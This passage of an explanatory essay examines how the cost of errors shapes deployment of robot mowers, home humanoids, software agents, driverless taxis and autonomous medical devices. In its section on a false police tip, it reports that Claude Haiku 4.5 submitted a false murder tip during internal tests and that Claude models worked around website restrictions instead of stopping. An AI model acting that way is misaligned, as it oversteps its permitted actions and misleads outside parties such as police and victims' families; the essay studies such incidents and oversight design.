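Robot mowers travel slowly too, but they carry spinning blades. The best published tests concern hedgehogs. Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch the animal before reacting, and some but not all caused injuries. Berger (2024) collected reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts in Germany, almost half of which died. People can rarely tell from a wound which tool made it, so that count can't show how many of the injuries came from robots.

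A child's bare foot is at risk for the same reason, and an owner indoors would not get there in time. Hedgehogs are active at night, so mowing only in daylight protects them, and children can be kept off the lawn while the mower runs. Both measures limit the conditions in which the mower operates, and neither requires anyone to watch it continuously.

### How much energy a falling humanoid releases

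Walking robots add the danger of falling, which a robot vacuum cleaner faces only at the top of the stairs. The kinetic energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, while a fall releases energy equal to the object's mass times gravitational acceleration times the distance fallen. The table applies these formulas to typical or illustrative machines.

| Robot and event | Energy, in joules |
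|---|---|
| 4 kg vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second | 0.2 |
| The same vacuum cleaner falling down a 2.6-metre staircase | about 100 |
| 30 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres | about 235 |
| The same humanoid with a 25 kg load that falls equally far | about 430 |
| 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres | about 550 |

When it falls, the 30-kilogram humanoid releases about 1,300 times as much energy as the moving vacuum cleaner carries. A 10-kilogram suitcase dropped from ceiling height would release about the same amount. Only part of that energy would reach a person in the way, because the floor and the robot's own body absorb the rest, but far less than the full amount would be enough to injure a toddler or a frail adult.

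In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, Brooks argues that a humanoid's motors make its falls worse. People have springy legs, with tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Current humanoids have stiff legs and balance mostly by a method more than 50 years old that uses force sensors in the soles of the feet. When the robot starts to tip, powerful motors put energy into the legs. If it recovers, the legs push against the ground and remove that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the energy stays in the legs, which can swing and hit whatever is nearby.

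Small humanoids that seem safe are a poor guide to how safe large ones are. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy needed to move it rises at least eightfold. Its centre of mass also drops twice as far in a fall, which releases 16 times as much gravitational energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

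Brooks bases this argument on mechanics and his decades of building robots, not on injury statistics. He also runs a company that sells wheeled robots, but the mechanics are sound. A low injury count would prove little while so few people live with a humanoid.

A stuck robot vacuum cleaner can stop safely almost anywhere, but a standing humanoid has to keep working to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, as on industrial robots, could make it fall over. Brooks faced a milder version of this problem with the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer, whose arms could have dropped onto someone when the power went off. The engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the turning motors to brake the arms. Brooks thinks a comparable device for a falling humanoid still has to be invented.

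### Lighter bodies, softer drives and wheels

NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, is 5 feet 5 inches tall but weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kilograms), according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*. It is as tall as many adults at perhaps half the weight, so 1X has avoided much of the penalty that Brooks's scaling argument predicts. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch statement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), also describes motors that move the limbs through tendons, so that they move more gently and yield to people, and a soft body made of a polymer lattice. Padding spreads the impact of a fall over a longer distance, which reduces the average force but not the energy. If it compresses by 3 centimetres where a hard shell would give by 3 millimetres, the average force is ten times lower.

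1X calls the robot "uniquely safe", but its statement includes no impact tests. Brooks reads the industry's turn to lightweight machines as a sign that makers have acknowledged the danger. But light robots, Brooks argues, can't carry much or help an old person stand up, and elder care is one of the main reasons for building humanoids. 1X's figures partly contradict this: it says NEO can lift over 150 pounds and carry 55. However strong its motors are, though, a 66-pound robot may tip over if a heavy adult leans on it. Carrying a full 55-pound load also nearly doubles the energy released if the robot falls.

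*Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force, which should help with glassware, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Other makers have left out the hardest parts of a humanoid. Weave Robotics sells the Isaac 1, a home robot that folds laundry and tidies up, for $7,999. It has wheels and no fingers (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). A robot on a wide wheeled base can stand still with its motors off, so its stop button can cut power without making it fall. However, it can't climb stairs or do tasks that need fingers. Makers can also let owners limit where a robot goes. NEO's owners can set zones that it will never enter. The Robot Report lists this as a privacy feature, but owners could also use it to keep the robot away from a nursery or a staircase.

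### Which humanoids have reached ordinary homes

1X began taking orders for NEO on October 28, 2025, at $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription with later delivery. Even the monthly price is likely to be far too high for average households, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. 1X promised that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", a person who guides the robot remotely.

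The first reviewers found that NEO relied heavily on remote operators. entropytown (2025), a small blog, reports the Wall Street Journal's verdict that the robot was "still part human" and could not yet do household tasks on its own. itcanthink's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* praises the robot's design but reports that many viewers felt betrayed because people had remotely operated it in large parts of the launch videos.

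A year later, 1X had started producing NEO at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Robots from the line went first to 1X's own laboratory and to internal home testing, according to a company press release carried by ohsem.me. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3. As of early December, there was no confirmed report that an ordinary customer had received one.

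Part of the robot was already in use, though. Koetsier describes a video in which someone asks for a film and a NEO head, rejected as a factory defect and propped above some books, chooses one and starts it. 1X employees were using such heads to control their houses. A head on a shelf can't trip over a child or drop a plate, and if it picks the wrong film, someone can ask for another.

NEO's competitors are at a similar stage. The company Sunday plans to test its robot, Memo, with invited "Founding Families" in late 2026, according to the industry site humanoid.guide. Another company, Figure, has tested its robots in homes it rented for the purpose.

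Humanoids are scarce in homes, as the claim that deployment follows error cost would predict, but danger doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. They are also scarce in workplaces, where an employer can fence them off, evidently because they aren't useful enough yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand, at most, were working. Most of the others were for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had revenue of just $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

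### Success rates in unfamiliar homes

Figure has run the most informative public test of home robots' usefulness. In September 2026 the company sent robots running its Helix 2.5 software into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure had trained the software on these tasks elsewhere, but it had collected no data in the test homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots.

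Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes* reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, or folded the towel completely and placed it in the basket. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to ifanr's *Figure Sends Its Robot Into Strangers' Homes* (2026). A version without Figure's large set of data on human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent.

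That is real progress towards robots that can work in unfamiliar homes. In July 2026, Brooks dismissed the industry's demonstrations as "humanoid theater", performed on film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's robots worked in real houses, including tight bedrooms, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted about four hours of footage. But Figure chose the homes and the three tasks, none of which required stairs. Salvador (2026) judges in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a substantial gap remains between such results and dependable household work.

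Suppose a robot succeeds at making a bed 56 percent of the time. The job takes the owner four minutes, and after a failure the owner has to spend two minutes undoing the robot's attempt before making the bed. The robot then saves an average of about 80 seconds per bed, or less if the owner has to spend time checking its work. This may underestimate the robot's usefulness, because a trial counted as a failure even if only one toy was left on the floor, but it may also overestimate it, because a pass-or-fail score gives a broken lamp the same weight as a forgotten toy.

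Sunday reports a much higher success rate on a narrower job, 99.1 percent for folding laundry in homes new to its robot. The company evaluated 778 attempts and published its margins of error, which is more than almost any competitor discloses, according to humanoid.guide. If all 778 attempts count towards that rate, about seven failed. The site also calls the test "self-graded homework", because Sunday chose the homes and the task and measured the results itself. Laundry is a good choice for a first product because a badly folded shirt does no harm.

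Neither result gives the rate at which a robot in a customer's home needs human help, and demonstration videos don't either. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing autonomous action, one was partly labelled, and five had no label. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X. None identified moments when a person was steering. A label is only the maker's claim, but without one viewers can't tell whether the robot is acting on its own or a person is controlling it.

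### What a remote operator can and can't correct

A remote operator is useful when the robot's mistake leaves things much as they were. If NEO fails to pick up a sock, a person can try again with a different grip. The operator can also recognise an unfamiliar object or work out how a particular dishwasher opens, and a half-minute delay does no harm in either case. But if NEO drops a glass, the glass breaks before the operator can intervene.

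A fall leaves no time to pause and wait for an operator. An object dropped from 0.8 metres hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. A robot that topples from a slight lean takes roughly a second, but in that time the video has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the command has to travel back. Balance therefore has to be automatic, like braking in a robotaxi. The operator may still prevent some falls by noticing a toy on the floor before the robot steps on it.

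The lack of touch is a less obvious limitation. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson in which a person took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled several attempts and took four times as long. An operator who works from video alone similarly can't feel what the robot is touching, however good its hands are. Some research systems transmit forces to the operator's fingers.

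1X's arrangement also differs from that of robotaxis in that the owner books an Expert in advance, for a chore the robot is known to be unable to do. This works for laundry, but it doesn't help if the robot unexpectedly gets into trouble, unless 1X also keeps people on call.

Remote sessions can reduce the need for later ones, because each produces training data showing what the robot sensed and what a competent person did next. Variety in that data seems to matter a lot. In tests by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025, a household robot model followed instructions outside its training data 94 percent of the time, but only 33 percent when the company left out data from robots it had placed in many other homes. Another company, Figure, gets variety by recording people as they go about their own tasks. It says it gathers about 35 minutes of such data every second, equivalent to recording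 2,100 people at once. This doesn't require an operator to control a robot in a customer's kitchen, but the recordings show people succeeding, so they contain few examples of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes.

### The wages and privacy costs of remote help

A Waymo helper answers one car's question and moves on to the next, but someone who folds laundry through a robot can't help another robot until the laundry is done. If operators cost $20 an hour, NEO's $499 subscription would pay for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot.

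Even partial autonomy reduces the cost of human operators. Suppose a robot attempts three chores a day, and an operator spends ten minutes finishing each one it fails. The operator would cost about $130 a month at Figure's 56 percent success rate and about $3 at Sunday's 99.1 percent. A company that expects rapid improvement can therefore afford to launch a mediocre robot with heavy human help, but it loses a great deal of money if the robot doesn't improve.

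Training humanoid robots can be tedious. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee so that it learns the task. People who do this work are training machines that may replace them. According to Scientific American, most humanoids are still learning from such operators or in simulators.

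For the household, the main drawback is the loss of privacy. 1X's job adverts sought operators to run robots "in customer homes". Owners who book a session know when someone will be looking, and NEO can blur faces and stay out of forbidden rooms. But blurring faces doesn't hide a prescription on the counter or a bank statement on the table. The operator also controls the robot's hands, so a dishonest one could open a drawer. Operators may also see visitors and children who never agreed to be watched.

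The leaked Roomba pictures show that the privacy risk extends beyond the operator. If a company keeps recordings for training, everyone who later labels or reviews them may also see the home. This harm can occur even when the human backup does its job perfectly, so a higher success rate for chores completed with remote help doesn't show that the arrangement is harmless. A buyer would need to know who can watch, how long the company keeps the recordings and whether refusing to share them makes the robot less useful.

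### Robots that anyone nearby can redirect

The warehouse robots made by Brooks's current company, Robust AI, avoid these drawbacks by relying on whoever is nearby instead of on remote operators. A worker can move a robot by grabbing its body or its handlebar, which amplifies the person's push. Some customers don't connect the robots to outside networks. The company receives reports from the others, which help it find faults. The person at the handlebar sees the whole scene, feels the robot move and works without any transmission delay, and no stranger has to look through a camera.

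This is the Roomba's handle adapted for a heavier machine, and it suits a warehouse better than a home. In a warehouse, workers are usually close by, and a robot that stops in an aisle can wait for them. At home, the owner may be at work or too frail to push a heavy robot. This is a serious drawback for elder care, because the frailest people need the robot most and are least able to help it when it stops.

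It also conflicts with Brooks's own safety advice to stay 3 metres away, because a person has to be close to a robot to grab it. A walking humanoid would have to be safe to touch before it could use this kind of backup. Wheeled home robots such as the Isaac 1 could use it much sooner, provided they are stable and give way when pushed.

Owners could also let a humanoid work only when nobody is home. 1X already suggests scheduling chores and coming back to a cleaner house. With the house empty, a fall would damage furniture instead of a person, and a remote operator would see only empty rooms. But nobody would be there to pick the robot up, or to notice a tap left running or a pan left on the stove, which could then do far more damage.

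## Software agents and the actions they may take without approval

A software agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Agents often work unsupervised, as a humanoid robot might in an empty house, but they have no body that could fall on anyone. Their mistakes range from a typo in a draft to a deleted customer database. Because the same model can do both low-stakes and high-stakes work, agents come close to the test that Brooks's third claim needs, in which the stakes change but the technology stays the same.

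Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 actions from software that other companies had built on Claude. They also studied sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow work from start to finish. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the actions instead of reading them themselves.

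About 73 percent of the sampled actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers treat 73 percent as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. A person who was involved also may not have checked the action. Some customers, however, may review results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

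The sample counts actions, not jobs, so a coding agent's 50 edits to one file count 50 times as much as another agent's single disastrous email. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight that nobody could undo.

People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If supervision depended only on how much harm an error could do, we would not expect it to decrease as tasks got harder, although harder tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

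### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The median turn took 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

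Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder work that needs more correction. Users supplied corrections or missing technical context in only 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users already had all the help they needed. To find out whether supervision improved, researchers would have to count the errors that users missed under each method.

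At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code was also improving during this period, so the figures don't show that the interventions people stopped making had been useless.

Claude Code also defers to its users. It stopped to ask them for clarification more often than they interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The researchers caution that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

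### Why coding came first

Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers were the first to build and use agents on a large scale, which explains some of this lead. But errors in code are also unusually easy to find and undo.

Automated tests run the changed program and compare its output with the expected output, which reveals many errors within minutes. Version control, software that records every change, can restore an earlier version. A programmer can read the changes before customers get them, and the code can wait if the programmer is busy. Coding therefore fits both halves of Brooks's generalisation, because a person is in the loop and an error caught before release does little harm beyond the time needed to fix it.

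Anthropic contrasts this with law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort. A lawyer can't test a contract by running it, for example. Agents may spread more slowly in such fields because each check takes more work, even where mistakes are no more harmful than in software.

These protections have gaps. Tests find only the errors that someone thought to test for, and the programmers in the eye-tracking experiment overlooked most of the rest. Version control restores the code but doesn't undo what the code has already done. If a faulty release charges customers twice, going back to the old version prevents more double charges but doesn't refund the customers who were already overcharged.

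### Email, money and live systems

Claude also scored the sampled actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. A risk score of 1 means that a failure would have no consequences. The table shows the average scores for some groups of similar actions.

| Task | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email and alerting people to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
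| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |

In these examples, agents act less independently where the risk is higher, which fits the third claim. But Anthropic listed these groups because each was extreme in either risk or autonomy, and choosing groups that way tends to produce this pattern by itself. The full set of groups is better evidence, and few of them combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

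The score for cryptocurrency trading looks too low if the money was real, since a completed trade usually can't be reversed. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades had been carried out or only simulated. This problem arises generally when a model rates the danger of its own actions from the text it is given, because the danger often depends on what the actions affect outside that text.

Email, money and live systems need different kinds of approval because their errors are hard to undo for different reasons. Nobody can take back an email that someone has read, but an unsent draft does no harm. An agent can write any number of drafts and leave the sending to its user, who can check the recipient and the text in a few seconds. A purchase has a known price, and the shop may give a refund, so it makes sense to require approval only above a certain amount.

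A change to a live system can affect every customer at once. Engineers can limit the damage by releasing the change to a small share of customers first and withdrawing it if faults appear. Deleting data is riskier than changing code, because deleted data can't be restored without a backup. A person should therefore confirm deletions, even when the agent is allowed to edit code without approval.

### Choosing the cheapest review that meets a target

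A company can also measure how much review an agent needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a reliability target and look for the cheapest review policy that meets it. They tested their method on agents that audit hospital records. In one task, the agent had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the patient's record, answered yes or no (or explained why the question could not be settled), and gave its confidence as a percentage.

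The policy is a confidence threshold, much like Chow's reject rule. Answers at or above the threshold go through unchecked and a clinician reviews the rest. Let s be the share of answers that go through, a the accuracy of those answers, and b the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

sa + (1 − s)b

If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that meets the target with the fewest reviews. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system, requiring it to beat the target by five percentage points. They then tested that fixed threshold on the other half. The resulting policy qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability was at or above the target. The five-point margin guards against thresholds that did well by luck. Across a range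 of targets, 95 percent of policies qualified with the margin and only 46 percent without it.

The table gives results for five of the systems with a target of 76 percent.

| System | Accuracy alone | Answers sent for review | Estimated reliability with review | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
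| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 would need 392 reviews per 1,000 audits and Sonnet 5 only 296. Sonnet's confidence better predicted whether its answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so the only workable threshold was one that sent everything to a clinician. GLM-5.2 was as accurate alone as Opus 5, but it sent so few answers for review that its lower confidence bound was 72.5 percent.

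No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies sent for review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 percent of them would be decided correctly. Sonnet's policy would still qualify if that figure were 68 percent, but the policy for another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, needs 89 percent. Real clinicians would receive the harder cases, and automation bias might also sway them toward the agent's answer.

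A target of 76 percent is also low for medical work. By the formula, about 84 percent of the unchecked Sonnet answers were right, so roughly 11 of every 100 audits would be wrong and unreviewed. With a target of 85 percent, every system would need review of more than 90 percent of its answers, largely because the five-point margin raises the requirement to 90 percent, and the clinicians themselves are assumed to be right only 90 percent of the time. A hospital that wanted higher reliability would need better reviewers as well as a better agent.

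The experiment counts every wrong answer equally, so a company would need to add READY's optional limit on severe errors before using the method for payments or deletions. Audits are also convenient because a clinician can review one after the agent has finished and before anyone acts on it. But when a person steps in halfway through a task, the agent's later actions change, so the company has to run or simulate the agent under each policy it is considering instead of reusing saved results.

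### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A review policy does little good if its designers misjudge which actions are dangerous. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

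Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and other incidents, some on websites run by US government agencies. In most of the incidents, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The police replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

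Both positions are reasonable. The tip did little harm, but only because of a spam filter that wasn't part of Anthropic's test. A more convincing tip could have taken up detectives' time or raised a family's hopes, and none of that harm would have fallen on Anthropic. We can't infer much from one harmless outcome about how much harm to expect from letting a model submit forms to random websites.

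Whoever set up the test seems to have treated filling out a web form as low-risk. On most sites it is, but the same click can order a brochure or send a tip about a murder. The error was also very hard to notice. Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, published on a Ukrainian news site, that Anthropic found the cases during a review, begun in July, of its models' activity.

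Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Sizov adds that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. This restricts where the agents can act, so nobody has to judge each form submission separately. The tests become less realistic, but sending a form to a real police department rarely adds much to a test. Customers can't apply the same remedy to their own agents, which often have to act on live websites.

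### Approval fatigue and what can replace constant approval

Customers could instead approve every action. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If it asked for approval once a minute, an illustrative rate, the average user would get 1,200 requests a week. At the rate in the earlier sample, only about ten of them would concern an irreversible action. People who get so many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. The radar operators had a similar problem, but here the person has to press a button each time, which can make the supervision look more careful than it is.

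Anthropic argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules about whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the vigilance experiments support its point about constant approval. Monitoring works less well for irreversible actions such as sending an email, which an agent can do in a fraction of a second, before anyone can intervene.

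It is better for the system to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. In the example, this would reduce 1,200 requests a week to about ten, and the user could read each one properly. But the system would have to recognise such actions, which can look routine, as the Philadelphia form did. A company could instead use a crude rule, such as requiring approval for anything sent to an outsider. This would produce some needless requests, but it would have covered that form.

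Sampled review can replace approval for small errors that keep recurring. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 customer emails a day, 1 percent of them are wrong, and an employee reads 50 chosen at random each day. The employee has about a 40 percent chance of seeing a wrong one on the first day and a 92 percent chance within five days. After five days, about 50 wrong emails have gone out. That may be tolerable if they give the wrong opening hours, but not if each one cancels someone's insurance.

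A spending limit works even when nobody is watching the agent. An agent with a limit of $200 a month can't spend more, however poor its judgement, provided the payment company enforces the limit and the agent can't change it. But limits for individual users don't cap the total loss from a fault that all the agents share. A million users with the same faulty agent could lose $200 million in a month, so the developer also needs a way to stop all payments at once.

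Undo functions help only if someone notices the mistake in time. A ten-minute delay before an email goes out lets a user cancel it after spotting a wrong address, but would have made no difference in Philadelphia, where nobody was looking. A daily list of everything the agent has sent, bought or deleted would make an undo function more useful, especially if it were short enough to read.

Limits and undo functions can reduce the harm from an agent's errors enough to make it reasonable to let the agent act alone, even if it makes just as many. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending a legal notice or reporting someone to the police, remain harmful if done in error, whatever the settings. The agent should wait for a person's approval before taking these actions, and its requests should be rare enough that the person still reads them.

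## Laws, permits and insurance: how error cost enters deployment decisions

People who use software agents can mostly decide which actions need their approval. A company that wants to put an empty car on a public street, or let a program renew prescriptions, needs permission from an authority and usually insurance. If deployment depends on how much harm errors can cause, authorities and insurers should demand more evidence or more human backup as the potential harm increases.

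### California's permit stages

A driverless taxi service in California needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers.

A company starts by testing with a driver. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the test driver has to sit in the driver's seat, supervise the car and take over when necessary. The company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and it can't charge for rides. It has to complete a minimum distance before it can test without a driver. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires the company to complete a second minimum distance without a driver before it can move from testing to regular service.

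| Vehicle | Test miles with a driver | Test miles without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Car | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Truck over 10,000 pounds | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The required distance rises with the harm a vehicle could do, as the third claim predicts. But these distances are too short to prove that a vehicle is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. Showing that it matches the human rate of reported crashes would take Kalra and Paddock's 1.6 million miles. Test miles can reveal a bad system, but to approve a good one, the DMV must rely largely on the company's safety case. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

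Few companies have completed every stage. By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver and six had received a permit to test without one, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Three had obtained a permit for regular service, and only Waymo was running a commercial driverless taxi service.

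The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) leaves road safety to the DMV. It reviews a passenger safety plan, covering matters such as how passengers find the right car, reach the company's staff and get help if someone threatens them. In August 2026 it approved Waymo's plan for expanding into more of the state (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, it had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. The agency can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating domain, or require a person on board. These smaller penalties let it respond to errors that don't justify closing a whole service. The order that took Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026 was similarly limited, since Waymo's trips on ordinary streets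 continued.

### Staffing rules for remote helpers

California regulates remote drivers more strictly than remote assistants. A remote driver needs an individual permit, a licence held for at least three years and a nearly clean driving record, and the company has to explain how it will prevent fatigue. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, which can be foreign, and training for each type of request. Both must be able to stop the car.

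The difference makes sense because a remote driver can steer a car into something, while an assistant can only advise it. But bad advice can also be dangerous. In Austin, an assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus. The rules require assistants to be trained and tested on their knowledge, but don't limit how often their answers may be wrong.

The state will also learn little about how often assistants step in, the figure that companies refused to give Senator Markey. Companies must now report each "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, but a stop that an assistant resolves with advice doesn't count as one.

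During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly. Since July 2026, the rules have required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

California legislators also tried to set a minimum number of remote workers for driverless taxis. An early version of *SB 1246 (Cortese)* would have required one for every three cars. A later version, as summarised by the California Assembly, would have required one for every five. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty. The first ratio would have required 1,000 and the second 600.

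The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio of helpers to vehicles does not account for how often vehicles request help. The objection is sound. One helper for three cars is wasteful if each car needs a minute of help once a day, but if each needs a minute of help every two minutes, three cars generate more work than one person can do.

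SB 1246 became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they might run at once. They must also send local technicians to crashes immediately and report response times to the DMV every quarter. Remote drivers must be in the United States. The summary doesn't extend that requirement to remote assistants, so Waymo could apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines. The response times won't show whether the remote advice was right.

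Federal action has been less binding. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a letter NHTSA sent to developers on July 8. The agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, but it set no performance standard. Later that month, it invited comments on new guidance covering remote assistance and allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

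A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would let officials order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have two minutes to comply. One order would cover a whole fleet, so helpers would not have to handle each car separately. Companies would also have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds.

### Medical devices that advise and devices that decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over a thousand medical devices that use AI. Nearly all of them advise a clinician, who makes the decision. If a device decides alone, its maker can't count on a doctor to catch the device's errors, so the maker has to prove that the device is accurate without a doctor's help.

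In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result that no clinician has to interpret. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The trial compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. The table covers the 819 people with usable results from both the software and the graders.

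| Software's result | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87 percent of the people with more than mild disease and cleared 90 percent of the others. It doesn't start any treatment. Every patient it flags sees a specialist, who can find that the eyes need none, so a false alarm does little harm beyond an unnecessary appointment.

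False alarms would make up a larger share of referrals where the disease is rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had it, the software would refer about 87 of them and about 94 healthy people. More than half of the resulting specialist appointments would be unnecessary, which is a problem if people with the disease are waiting for one.

Nobody reviews the negative results, so the 25 people the software missed would depend on the next test. The disease usually develops over years, so another test in 12 months will often find it in time. The FDA also excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a specialist whatever the software finds.

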